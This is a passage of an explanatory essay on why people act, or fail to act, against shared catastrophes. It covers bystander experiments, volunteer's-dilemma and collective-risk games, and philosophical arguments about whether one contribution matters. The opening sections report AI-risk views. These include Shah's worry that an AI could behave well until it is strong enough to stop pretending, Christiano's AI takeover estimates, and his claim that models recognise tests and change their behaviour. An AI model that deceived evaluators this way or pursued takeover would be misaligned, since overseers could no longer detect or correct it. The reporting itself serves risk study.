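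A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR had much fuller access this time and again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow, which was the condition under which Shah had expected things to go badly.

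### Where Shah and Christiano stand now

Shah is still fairly optimistic. In an interview published in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default, but that it was plausible enough to justify significant effort. Wiblin, the interviewer, said they recorded it on 4 December 2025, so Shah couldn't have taken the July break-in into account.

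He still expects people to see many of the problems in advance, but he takes little comfort from how well current models behave, because the problems that first worried him haven't arrived yet. One of them is how to oversee a system whose reasoning people can't follow. An AI might also behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, so developers' methods have to keep working past that point, even though they can't be tested under those conditions beforehand.

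Shah's interview is a forecast, but it also includes a firsthand account of how problems get fixed inside a company. He told Wiblin that DeepMind could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time. A model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can interfere with several of the others. His team now needs people who can get an obvious improvement into the product more than people who can think of a better one. He also worries that AI will speed up technical research without speeding up governance. His 2019 picture, in which researchers see a problem and then solve it, therefore seems a little too optimistic, even if he is right that they want to solve it.

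Christiano has become far more worried. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people who wanted to stop them could not. A few days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking for himself, not the board.

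These numbers aren't directly comparable to his 10% from 2019, which measured lost value and had no date. But he said in 2019 that evidence from more powerful systems was the main thing that would change his mind, and he now describes the recent evidence as alarming.

His warning casts doubt on both parts of the optimists' forecast. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong, or to respond properly. Problems may also become harder to notice. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that AI systems can realise they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour in response. If so, the small deceptions Shah relied on as an early signal might not show up in tests.

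Christiano also thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop a rival from stealing their methods, a problem that people have noticed but not fixed. He thinks the companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks this could take six to twelve months, and that he admits few people share his view. He added that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but so far they haven't.

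### Using accidents as warning shots

If people mostly respond to failures they can see, preventing small failures might do harm. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have made this argument about AI, and Sterri and Skjelbred set it out and criticise it in *Automation and Its Discontents*. According to the argument, humanity may need a lasting ban on research into dangerous AI, but the public is unlikely to support one until it has seen AI do serious harm. Safety work makes accidents rarer and milder, so it might make a ban less likely and leave everyone in more danger. The three philosophers suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use one to win support for a ban.

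Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if there is no ban, *a* the chance of a visible accident, and *b* the chance that an accident leads to a ban. If a ban removes the danger completely, the overall risk is

*r*(1 − *ab*).

Suppose that without safety work *r* is 20% and *a* is 80%, and that safety work lowers *r* to 15% and *a* to 20%. If half of all accidents would lead to a ban, the overall risk is 12% without safety work and 13.5% with it, so the work does harm. If only one accident in ten would lead to a ban, the risk is 18.4% without the work and 14.7% with it, so the work helps. The proposal therefore depends on a large share of accidents leading to a ban.

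Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents are a reliable route to a ban. Companies that profit from AI can describe an accident as a technical glitch that they know how to fix. An accident too serious to explain away might also be too serious to recover from. There may also be no warning at all, if dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to overpower humans. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary.

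The July break-in is a partial test of this expectation. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and said it might be the last one. So the fear that there would be no warnings now looks weaker. But in the four months or so after the attack, it led to slower training, an investigation and a lawsuit, not a ban. This is only one accident, and governments often take longer than four months to act. Still, it suggests that the chance of an accident this size leading to a ban is well below the even odds in the first example.

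Sterri and Skjelbred would rather make use of unemployment. They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly enough, labour movements could demand a ban in many countries at once, and that mass job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch. Their plan might mean supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Dangerous systems might also arrive before the backlash, though Sterri and Skjelbred think investors' need for profitable products makes that less likely.

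They also point out that it is hard to use an accident convincingly if you did nothing to prevent it. This gives concerned people a practical reason to keep working on prevention, and they can still use the accidents that happen anyway. METR's investigators did roughly that in August, when they published what they had learned from an attack nobody had deliberately allowed.

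## Does help become more likely when more people could give it?

People often expect others to avert a catastrophe because it would threaten billions of people, and somebody among them seems bound to step in. But when more people could help, each has a better excuse for leaving it to the rest. Economists and psychologists have studied which effect is stronger, mostly in small emergencies where one helper is enough.

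### When one volunteer is enough

Suppose a levee springs a leak at night, and any one villager can plug it by spending an hour outside in the rain. Several villagers have noticed the leak, but none can see what the others are doing. Each would rather go out than lose a house, but would prefer that a neighbour went. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, and it is now known by that name. A villager should go out if nobody else will and otherwise stay in, so the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

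In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) sets out the payoffs. A dry house has value *b*, and going out has a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A villager who goes out gets *b* − *c*. One who stays in gets *b* if anyone else goes and nothing if nobody does. One solution is for a single villager to go while the rest stay in, since nobody would then gain by switching. But any of the *n* villagers could be the one who goes, and they have no way to choose without a rota or a chance to talk. The alternative is for each villager to stay in with the same probability, *q*.

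For that to be stable, going out and staying in must be equally good. If going out were better, everyone would go, and each could then safely have stayed in. If staying in were better, nobody would go, and each would regret it. Staying in turns out badly only if all *n* − 1 others stay in too, which has probability *q*^(*n* − 1), so

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)),

which gives

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

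The village floods if all *n* villagers stay in, and the probability of that is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

Suppose each villager finds going out a fifth as bad as having a flooded house. A lone villager always goes, so the leak never floods the village. With two villagers, each stays in 20% of the time, and the village floods 4% of the time. With ten, each stays in about 84% of the time, and the risk of a flood is about 17%. The risk keeps rising as the village grows but never passes 20%.

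The limit arises because villagers leave the decision to chance only when they are indifferent between going out and staying in. That requires the probability that all the *others* stay in to equal *c*/*b*, which is 20% however many others there are. Each villager's own chance of going out keeps the total risk slightly below 20%, but this chance shrinks as the village grows. The limit falls with the cost of going out, so if that cost were 1% of the value of a house, even a huge village would flood no more than 1% of the time. The villagers also gain nothing on average by hoping someone else will go, because staying in is worth exactly *b* − *c*, the same as going out.

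### When only some people care

Diekmann's villagers would all go out if they were alone. Many real people wouldn't, and Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, shows that this can reverse the result. In his model, only a share *s* of people value the outcome more than it costs them to produce it. He calls these people moral, and they are the concerned people of this game. The rest never help. Nobody can tell who is who, but everyone knows *s*. A concerned person then helps with probability

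(1/*s*) × (1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))),

or with certainty if that comes to more than 1. With the cost still at a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| People who could help | Somebody helps, if everyone is concerned | Somebody helps, if 10% are concerned | Each concerned person helps, if 10% are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 83% | 65% | 100% |
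| 20 | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 16% |

If only a tenth of people are concerned, a lone person will probably not be one of them. A group of ten has about a 65% chance of containing at least one concerned person, and in a group that small every concerned person acts. Once the group has more than sixteen people, concerned people start relying on one another to act, and beyond seventeen, help becomes very slightly less likely as the group grows. In a group of twenty, help is equally likely whether everyone is concerned or only a tenth are, because each concerned person is more likely to act when fewer people are concerned.

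Concerned people act because they can't count on anyone else. In this example, it is worth acting whenever the chance that nobody else will act is above 20%. If each member of a group of ten has a 10% chance of being concerned, a concerned member faces a 39% chance that none of the other nine is, and so should clearly act. If all ten were concerned and the other nine were sure to act, the chance that nobody else would act would be zero, and the tenth would not need to.

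This depends on concerned people knowing how few they are. Suppose each concerned person in the group of ten wrongly believes that everybody cares. Each then helps only 16% of the time, and the chance that anyone helps drops from 65% to about 15%. If instead all ten care and each thinks that hardly anyone else does, all ten go out to plug one leak, which wastes effort but doesn't make anyone less safe. So the sleepwalk bias that Schubert describes could be useful where one volunteer is enough.

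Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people at a laboratory in Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 so that a recipient, who had nothing, got €5. One, two or three people could help each recipient, and a second payment added nothing. Over the whole experiment, people paid 56% of the time when alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes.

He classed people as concerned if they had paid when alone in the first stage. He then put everyone into pools of six, from which their partners would come, and told them how many people in their pool had paid. When only they could pay, concerned people did so about 85% of the time, whether their pool held few concerned people or mostly concerned people, so the makeup of the pool doesn't seem to have changed how much they cared about the recipient. When others could also pay, concerned people paid less often if their pool was mostly concerned, which gave them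 more reason to expect someone else to pay. In pairs, they paid 52% of the time in those pools and 69% in pools with few concerned people. In groups of three, they paid 40% and 60% of the time.

In the last stage, participants chose what to do for each possible make-up of the pool. When only one person in six was concerned, the recipient was 19 percentage points more likely to get the money from a pair than from a lone person, and 29 points more likely to get it from a group of three. When all six were concerned, the recipient was more likely to get the money from a lone person, by 18 points compared with a pair and 9 points compared with a group of three. The advantage shifted from groups to the lone person at about five concerned people out of six.

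Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 earlier studies of people in need of help. Help was more likely from a lone person in 32 of them and from a group in 48. Groups tended to do better where lone people seldom helped, and the two did equally well where a lone person had about an 80% chance of helping. He acknowledges that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because he compared the lone person's rate of helping with the gap between groups and lone people, which he had calculated from that same rate. A study in which lone people helped a lot by chance would therefore fit the pattern even if the pattern weren't real. The Hamburg experiment doesn't have this flaw, because he used separate decisions to measure how many people were concerned.

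### What happens to the person in need

People are less likely to help when others could help too, a finding known as the bystander effect. Research on it began after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964 and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing. Later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story had already prompted one of the best-known experiments in psychology.

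Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk about their problems over an intercom from separate rooms. One voice was a recording of a student who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. Each real student believed that nobody else, one other student or four other students were listening. Before the voice cut out, 85% of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The students who stayed in their rooms didn't seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Those who believed others were listening said they had been aware of them but that this hadn't affected what they did.

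The victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure would have been about the same with one, two or five bystanders. If five people each have a 31% chance of going for help and decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two people at 62% it is 86%, and with one person it is 85%. The larger group was slower, though. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone bystander had about an even chance of having helped, while five bystanders had no chance.

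These are calculations because each group contained only one real student, who couldn't see anyone else. When people can see one another, they may take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Their decisions are then no longer independent, and calculations like these overstate the victim's chance of getting help. That seems a real possibility with slow-moving dangers, where most people can see most others carrying on as usual.

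In public conflicts, at least, help becomes more likely when more people are present. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 such conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds by about 10%. Even so, most bystanders did not help. On average, about sixteen people were present and fewer than four intervened.

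The researchers counted even a calming gesture as help, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who helped only by speaking. Earlier researchers who used police files found help in 11% to 74% of cases, and Philpot and colleagues think such files leave out a lot. They didn't test whether each person is less likely to help in a larger crowd, and because they only observed, they can't be sure that the extra people caused the extra help.

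*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (2020), also by Campos-Mercade, measures both sides in one experiment. A victim started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose beforehand how long to wait for someone else to step in.

| Bystanders | Each one helps at once | Each one never helps | The victim gets help |
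|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

People in larger groups mostly put off helping rather than refusing, which suggests that they still felt responsible and hoped someone else would go first. About 30% of the participants never helped. Campos-Mercade thinks victims did better with more bystanders because a lone bystander is quite often one of these people, while a group of four rarely consists entirely of them. Victims also got help sooner on average with four bystanders (3.2 seconds) than with one (5.6 seconds), though that difference could be due to chance. But a victim who needed help immediately was better off with one bystander, who helped immediately 61% of the time, than with two or four, when someone did so only 34% of the time.

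Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, put people in groups of seven, gave them £10 each and let them pass some of it to a single recipient. When a random draw decided whose choice counted, 44% gave something. The other 56% were not relying on others when they held back, because only one person's choice could count. When the recipient got money if anyone gave, only 33% gave, but the recipient's chance of getting anything rose from 44% to 89%, and the average amount rose too.

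Fromell and colleagues also found that people who gave nothing expected less giving from the rest of their group than givers did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were relying on others to give. Perhaps they assumed that other people were like themselves, or felt less guilty about keeping the money if everyone else was keeping theirs. The Hamburg participants did rely on one another, but they had been told how their partners had behaved. Without such information, people who say that others will help may sometimes be making an excuse rather than saying what they expect.

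Very large groups also produce far more volunteers than Diekmann's equation predicts. Kopányi-Peuker offered everyone in a group €10 if at least one person volunteered, which cost each volunteer €5 or €8. In a group of about 100 where volunteering cost €5, the equation gives each person less than a 1% chance of volunteering, but 21% did. Every group of fifteen or more got a volunteer, compared with only about half of the groups of three. There were only two groups of about 100, one at each cost, but the result is so far from the prediction that chance is unlikely to explain it.

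Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, summarizes the experiments similarly, saying that researchers find each person helps less in a larger group but typically do not find that help becomes less likely overall. Theorists have proposed various repairs to the model. For example, *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that if the burden on each volunteer shrinks as more people volunteer, a larger group can be more likely to act, provided the burden is small enough to begin with.

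Ginzburg's own model is less reassuring about difficult tasks. In it, people look for a fact that everyone in their network will learn if one of them finds it, and effort improves their chances without guaranteeing success. If the fact tends to turn up quickly, a larger network is more likely to find it. If finding it tends to take a lot of work, people in a larger network cut back their effort so much that the network becomes less likely to find it. By this logic, a large village would be good at noticing that its levee leaks but might be bad at working out why. Ginzburg doesn't test this, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about stopping street fights also apply to long research into a new danger.

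### Disasters that need many contributors

One volunteer can't avert most catastrophes. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues devised the collective-risk game for dangers that many people have to pay to prevent, with climate change in mind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six people start with €40 each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. In each round, each player can give nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reaches the target, the players keep the money they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money too, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the version.

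Five of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at a 50% risk and none at 10%. The failures at 10% are understandable, since a player who gives a fair share of €20 ends up with €20 if the group succeeds, while a player in a group that gives nothing has a 90% chance of keeping €40, or €36 on average. At a 50% risk, both outcomes are worth €20. At 90%, giving nothing leaves a player with only €4 on average, so everyone in those groups was much better off if the target was met, yet half the groups missed it.

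The game is harder than the volunteer's dilemma because one generous player can't reach the target alone. The target is half of the players' combined money, and whenever a player gives nothing, the others must cover that player's €20 share. Extra people help with a danger like this only if the target stays the same. A seventh player would make €120 easier to reach, but if the target rose to €140, each player's fair share would still be €20 and one more person might not pay it.

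Later experimenters changed the conditions one at a time, and what players know about the target seems to matter a lot. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing a known threshold can make cooperation almost certain, even if players don't know how bad the consequences would be. But cooperation collapses when they don't know where the threshold is. This is probably because a group that is €2 short of a known target can see that another €2 will prevent disaster. When the target is unknown, another €2 only makes disaster a little less likely, and each player is tempted to keep it. Nobody can say how much prevention would be enough for an engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI system, so the discouraging result for unknown thresholds is the more relevant one.

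In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Communication did not change the behavior of committed free riders, but it made cooperative players less likely to give up once their group had fallen behind. Real campaigns may therefore gain more from encouraging willing people to continue than from arguing with the unwilling.

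The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes another experiment by Milinski, in which players cooperated less if the reward for success came several weeks later, and less still if the benefit went to future generations. The usual version of the game pays winners the same day, so it probably overstates how easily people would cooperate against an existential risk, where much of the benefit would go to future people. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that when wealth was unequal, poorer players contributed disproportionately, so a group that reaches its target may not have shared the cost evenly.

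### From laboratory games to catastrophes

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition and leave the rest alone. Campos-Mercade could show that concerned people do less when they are with other concerned people because he decided who was grouped with whom. Nobody could learn that from the history of Y2K, because the number of people working on the problem, the size of the danger and the quality of the warnings all changed together.

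But nobody in these games could lose more than a few tens of euros, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. People might do far more to save their lives than to save €40. They would also have to give far more, since a player contributes by pressing a button, while someone who works on pandemic prevention may give up years. In the volunteer's dilemma, people's willingness to help depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, and nobody has a good estimate of how potential helpers see that ratio for a catastrophe.

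Players also know that the danger exists, how many others could help and that a payment will work, while people facing a real catastrophe usually don't. Groups do badly even when only the threshold is uncertain, so the games probably overstate how well people would cooperate against an unfamiliar danger.

In other ways, the games understate the chance that someone will help. Strangers at separate computers can't pass a law, hire an engineer or divide the work in advance, as the Dutch did with their dike. A country with a working public health agency has made someone responsible for handling disease outbreaks, which gives its citizens a better reason to expect action than the number of people who could help.

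In the timing experiment, 98% of victims got help when four people could give it. That is a good result when the worst outcome is losing 20 points, but a 2% chance that nobody acts would be alarming if the danger could kill everyone.

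## What does one more contributor add?

What one more person adds depends heavily on the danger. A second country that builds an asteroid defence may add nothing, while a single country that lets a dangerous virus escape can undo everyone else's precautions. Economists sort such cases by how separate efforts combine into one result, a classification that goes back to Jack Hirshleifer. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett applied it to dangers that countries share.

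### Four ways in which efforts combine

For some dangers, only the best single effort counts. In Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, Barrett imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years and that engineers know how to deflect it. He thinks a single country would pay for the whole project if it had to, because it would gain far more than it spent. Similarly, Americans developed polio vaccines for Americans, and the rest of the world then used them. When no single country gains enough to pay alone, several have to share the cost, and they may fail to do so. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 the world's poorest people bore 90% of the burden of disease, but only 10% of research money went towards it.

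Other dangers have a threshold, as the levee does. In the simplest model of a pandemic, if each patient would infect three people when no one is immune, the outbreak shrinks once two-thirds of the population is immune. Above that share, other people's immunity gives some protection even to those who skipped the vaccine.

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so every cut adds to the total reduction, but many different combinations of countries could achieve the same total.

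Finally, the outcome can depend on the weakest effort. Smallpox could come back as long as one country still had it, so the campaign to eradicate it had to succeed everywhere. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others.

Others can make up for someone who does nothing about an asteroid, a levee or the climate. Another country can launch the rocket, other households can bring the number to 60, and other emitters can cut more deeply. But they can't make up for a laboratory that lets an engineered virus escape. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of causing a pandemic. If their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

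1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Even if nineteen of the twenty laboratories become perfectly safe, the last one leaves a 5% risk, which the others can reduce only by changing what that laboratory does, for example by paying for better equipment. Similarly, other countries paid about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox in the poor countries where it remained. This outside aid came to about $100 million, and the campaign saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Yet historians whom Barrett quotes judged that the campaign had barely enough money and only narrowly succeeded.

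When the outcome depends on the weakest effort, expecting others to do their part is a reason to do one's own. If one of the 20 laboratories removes its 5% risk while the rest change nothing, the total risk falls only from 64% to 62%. If the other 19 are already safe, the same precaution removes all the remaining risk. Players in experiments seem to respond to this. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that, as theory predicts, people free ride least when the outcome depends on the weakest effort and most when it depends on the best one. Free riding does less damage when the best effort counts because only one person needs to act, although people may still disagree about who that should be.

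Most people are not weak links. Someone with no laboratory can't release a virus from one, so that person can safely do nothing. But a health ministry that does nothing about an outbreak can let the disease persist, leaving everyone at risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor can cause a disaster without being careless or malicious. Suppose 20 laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus more infectious and must decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, but this is hard to judge, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of concluding that the benefits outweigh the harm. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one publishes is again 64%, rising to 92% with 50 laboratories.

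Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, so harmful steps happen too often. If the 20 laboratories agreed to publish only when most of them were in favour, the chance of publication would be practically zero, provided they made their mistakes independently. If they had all read the same misleading study, a vote would help much less.

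The curse is a particular danger for people who think nobody else will act. A government that has lost hope in other countries' climate policies might decide to cool the planet alone, by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It could conclude that nobody has done this yet because everyone is leaving the job to someone else. But other governments may have considered it and decided that it would do more harm than good. When one actor could do great harm by mistake, the fact that nobody has acted may be a reason to hold back, even though it is usually a reason to help with something like a leaking levee.

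### The chance of tipping the balance

In the levee example, one more household decides whether the village floods only if exactly 59 of the other 99 turn out. Its contribution is then pivotal, meaning that without it the village would have missed the threshold. If each of the others helps with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance of this is

C(99, 59) × *p*⁵⁹ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁰,

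where C(99, 59) is the number of ways to choose 59 households out of 99.

| Chance that each other household helps | Others expected to help | Chance that one more is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 | 1.3% |
| 60% | about 59 | 8% |
| 70% | about 69 | 0.7% |
| 80% | about 79 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 90% | about 89 | about 1 in 600 trillion |
| Unknown, with every rate equally likely | anywhere from 0 to 99 | 1% |

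The last row is the easiest to calculate. If the householder has no idea how willing the neighbours are, every number of helpers from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the chance that exactly 59 turn out is 1 in 100.

The chance that one more household is pivotal depends far more on how likely its neighbours are to help than on how many there are. In a village ten times as large, with 1,000 households and a threshold of 600, a helping rate of 60% gives a chance of about 2.6%, roughly two-thirds lower than in the original village. Raising the helping rate in the original village from 60% to 80% cuts the chance by a factor of almost 50,000. A contribution can still do more good in a larger group, even though it is less likely to matter, because more is at stake. One more helper saves 8 houses in expectation if 100 are at risk and the chance of being pivotal is 8%, but 26 if 1,000 are at risk and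 the chance is 2.6%.

Nobody should take the figure of 1 in 600 trillion literally, because it assumes that the householder knows the helping rate is 90% and that the neighbours don't influence one another. Suppose she is only 90% sure of that rate, and has no idea what it is if she's wrong. Her chance of being pivotal is then about 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000, and almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that her forecast is wrong. With 100 houses at stake, her help saves a tenth of a house in expectation, which is probably worth a few days' digging.

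Not knowing the threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the householder is certain that 75 others will dig, but the number of diggers needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. There is a 1% chance that exactly 76 are needed, which would make the householder's help decisive. An unknown threshold discouraged players in the collective-risk experiments, but it also makes it harder to say that enough people are already helping, because that requires knowing both how much work is enough and how much others are doing.

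### Diminishing returns and replacements

When efforts add up, each contribution helps, but usually less than the one before, because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. Suppose an extinction risk falls by one percentage point each time the number of researchers working on it doubles. Adding 10,000 researchers to a field of 10,000 would then lower the risk only as much as adding 100 to a field of 100. The 101st researcher would lower it by about 0.014 points and the 10,001st by about 0.00014 points.

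With 8 billion people alive, even the 10,001st researcher saves about 11,500 lives in expectation. The numbers are invented, and a real researcher might achieve nothing or make things worse. But the example shows that a contribution can lose 99% of its value and still save many lives if the danger is large enough.

Someone deciding whether to join a field of 10,000 researchers needs to know how much one more would lower the risk, and the average overstates this. The first 10,000 lower the risk by about 13 points in total, or 0.0013 points each, which is nine times as much as the next one will.

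A contribution is also worth less if someone else would have made it anyway. Venkatesh (2023) calls this pre-emption in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, and illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a scientist who disapproves of chemical weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, another scientist will certainly take the job and do equivalent work. The research could have enormous effects, but George's decision doesn't change whether it happens. The AI companies that Jones described use much the same reasoning to justify racing.

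Useful work can be replaceable too. Suppose a pandemic-prevention group has one vacancy, and the best applicant would do 100 units of good in it. If that applicant declines, there is an 80% chance that the group will find someone else, who would do 90 units. By taking the job, the best applicant adds

100 − 0.8 × 90 = 28 units.

But a runner-up who doesn't get the job may do other useful work. If that work is worth 50 units, the applicant adds another 0.8 × 50 = 40 units by taking the job, for a total of 68. The applicant then has to subtract whatever good they could have done elsewhere. Their contribution is therefore less than the full 100 units, but it may be more than 28.

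Replacement is most likely when there are more volunteers than places. If the village owns 60 shovels and 80 people want to dig, another volunteer takes a shovel that somebody else would have used. If there are spare shovels, the volunteer adds to the number digging. Venkatesh gives a similar example for emissions. When a government sells a fixed number of permits to pollute, a household that cuts its emissions may free up permits for other polluters, though environmentalists can prevent this by buying permits and never using them.

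Replacement can also be partial. Barrett points out that when one country does more to provide a public good, others may respond by doing less. If one household digs for ten extra days and its neighbours dig for four fewer as a result, the levee gains only six days' work. George's case is unusual because his replacement is certain in the story. Most people who say that someone else would do their job are predicting this, and they may be wrong if few people want the job or know how to do it.

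### Kagan and the value of a small chance

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this problem, in which many people together could do great good or harm but each seems to make no difference. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that a small chance of a large effect can be a strong reason to act. His main example is a shop that orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't change the order, but every 25th does. A customer who doesn't know how many others are buying has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the shop to order another 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the order.

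The same reasoning applies to the levee if every number of helpers is equally likely. One more household then has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 100 houses, so it saves one house on average.

Kagan adds that the effect of a purchase depends on the total number sold, not on the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the shop orders two more crates. If the person who bought the fiftieth chicken had stayed away, 66 people would have bought chickens and the shop would still have ordered two crates, even though that person seems to have triggered the second order. Similarly, when 76 households turn out to dig, the sixtieth to arrive makes no more difference to whether the levee holds than the seventy-sixth.

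Kagan accepts that if reliable informants told a customer that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, one more purchase would have no expected effect on the number of chickens ordered. Similarly, if a householder knows that 75 neighbours are digging and that 60 are enough, the risk of flooding gives no reason to join them. Kagan's argument relies on people not knowing how many others will act, so it is weakest for those who know most about this.

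### Budolfson and the safety margin

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know enough that they can't take the average effect of an act as the expected effect of one more. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. By Kagan's reasoning, one more customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so the expected effect of each purchase is about one extra shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures can see that he is very unlikely to sell exactly 18,001, so one more purchase has almost no expected effect.

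The unsold shirts are a buffer, a margin that absorbs small changes. Budolfson thinks the size of a buffer matters less than how reliably it is there. The levee has such a buffer when the helping rate is 90%. About 90 households dig and save 100 houses, an average of slightly more than one house each, but one more household adds almost nothing. Budolfson and Kagan reach the same conclusion when others are known to be enough, but they disagree about how often people are in that position.

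The same calculation shows that the average can also understate what one more household adds. At a helping rate of 60%, one more household saves about eight houses in expectation, while the average for 60 diggers is fewer than two houses each. Because of the buffer, one more household adds almost nothing when the village is well above its threshold, but it adds much more than the average when the village is close to it. Budolfson's objection is therefore a good reason to find out how close a group is to its threshold, but not to assume that one's own contribution is worthless.

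*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) also replies that if a buffer makes one more helper pointless, it usually makes a few more pointless too, so the group has no reason to recruit them and nobody has failed to do anything useful. This seems right for a village that expects 89 diggers and is considering asking five more. The argument is less reassuring if people already planning to dig use it to stay at home, because the buffer disappears once about 30 of them do.

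A separate argument concerns timing. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky describes Budolfson's view that a single car journey can't make climate change worse by pushing emissions over a threshold, because everyone else's emissions would cross it a moment later anyway. Nefsky notes one exception. If global emissions peaked just as they reached a threshold, others' emissions would not have crossed it later, so each journey would have made the difference. Timing can matter in protective work too. An extra digger may finish the levee only an hour sooner, but that matters if the flood arrives during that hour.

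### Nefsky and helping without making a difference

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky thinks the whole dispute rests on the mistaken assumption that an act can help to bring about a result only if the result would have been different without it. People who vote in a large election often think they are helping their candidate to win, even though they don't expect to cast the deciding vote, and she thinks they are right.

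Nefsky's standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people in a desert are painfully thirsty, and ten thousand others each have a pint of water they could add to a cart that will supply the thirsty people. Each pint gives each thirsty person only one more drop, too little to feel. Nefsky argues that giving a pint can still help, since the thirsty people might go without relief partly because too few others give theirs. More generally, she holds that an act can help if it could be part of what causes the result and if, when the act is done, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

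The second condition rules out pointless contributions. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives the example of passengers who bail out a leaking ship, unaware that infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. A passenger's bailing may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the ship was never going to sink. A seventy-sixth digger is in the same position if 75 are certain to be enough. Nefsky therefore agrees with Kagan and Budolfson that preventing the flood gives this person no reason to dig.

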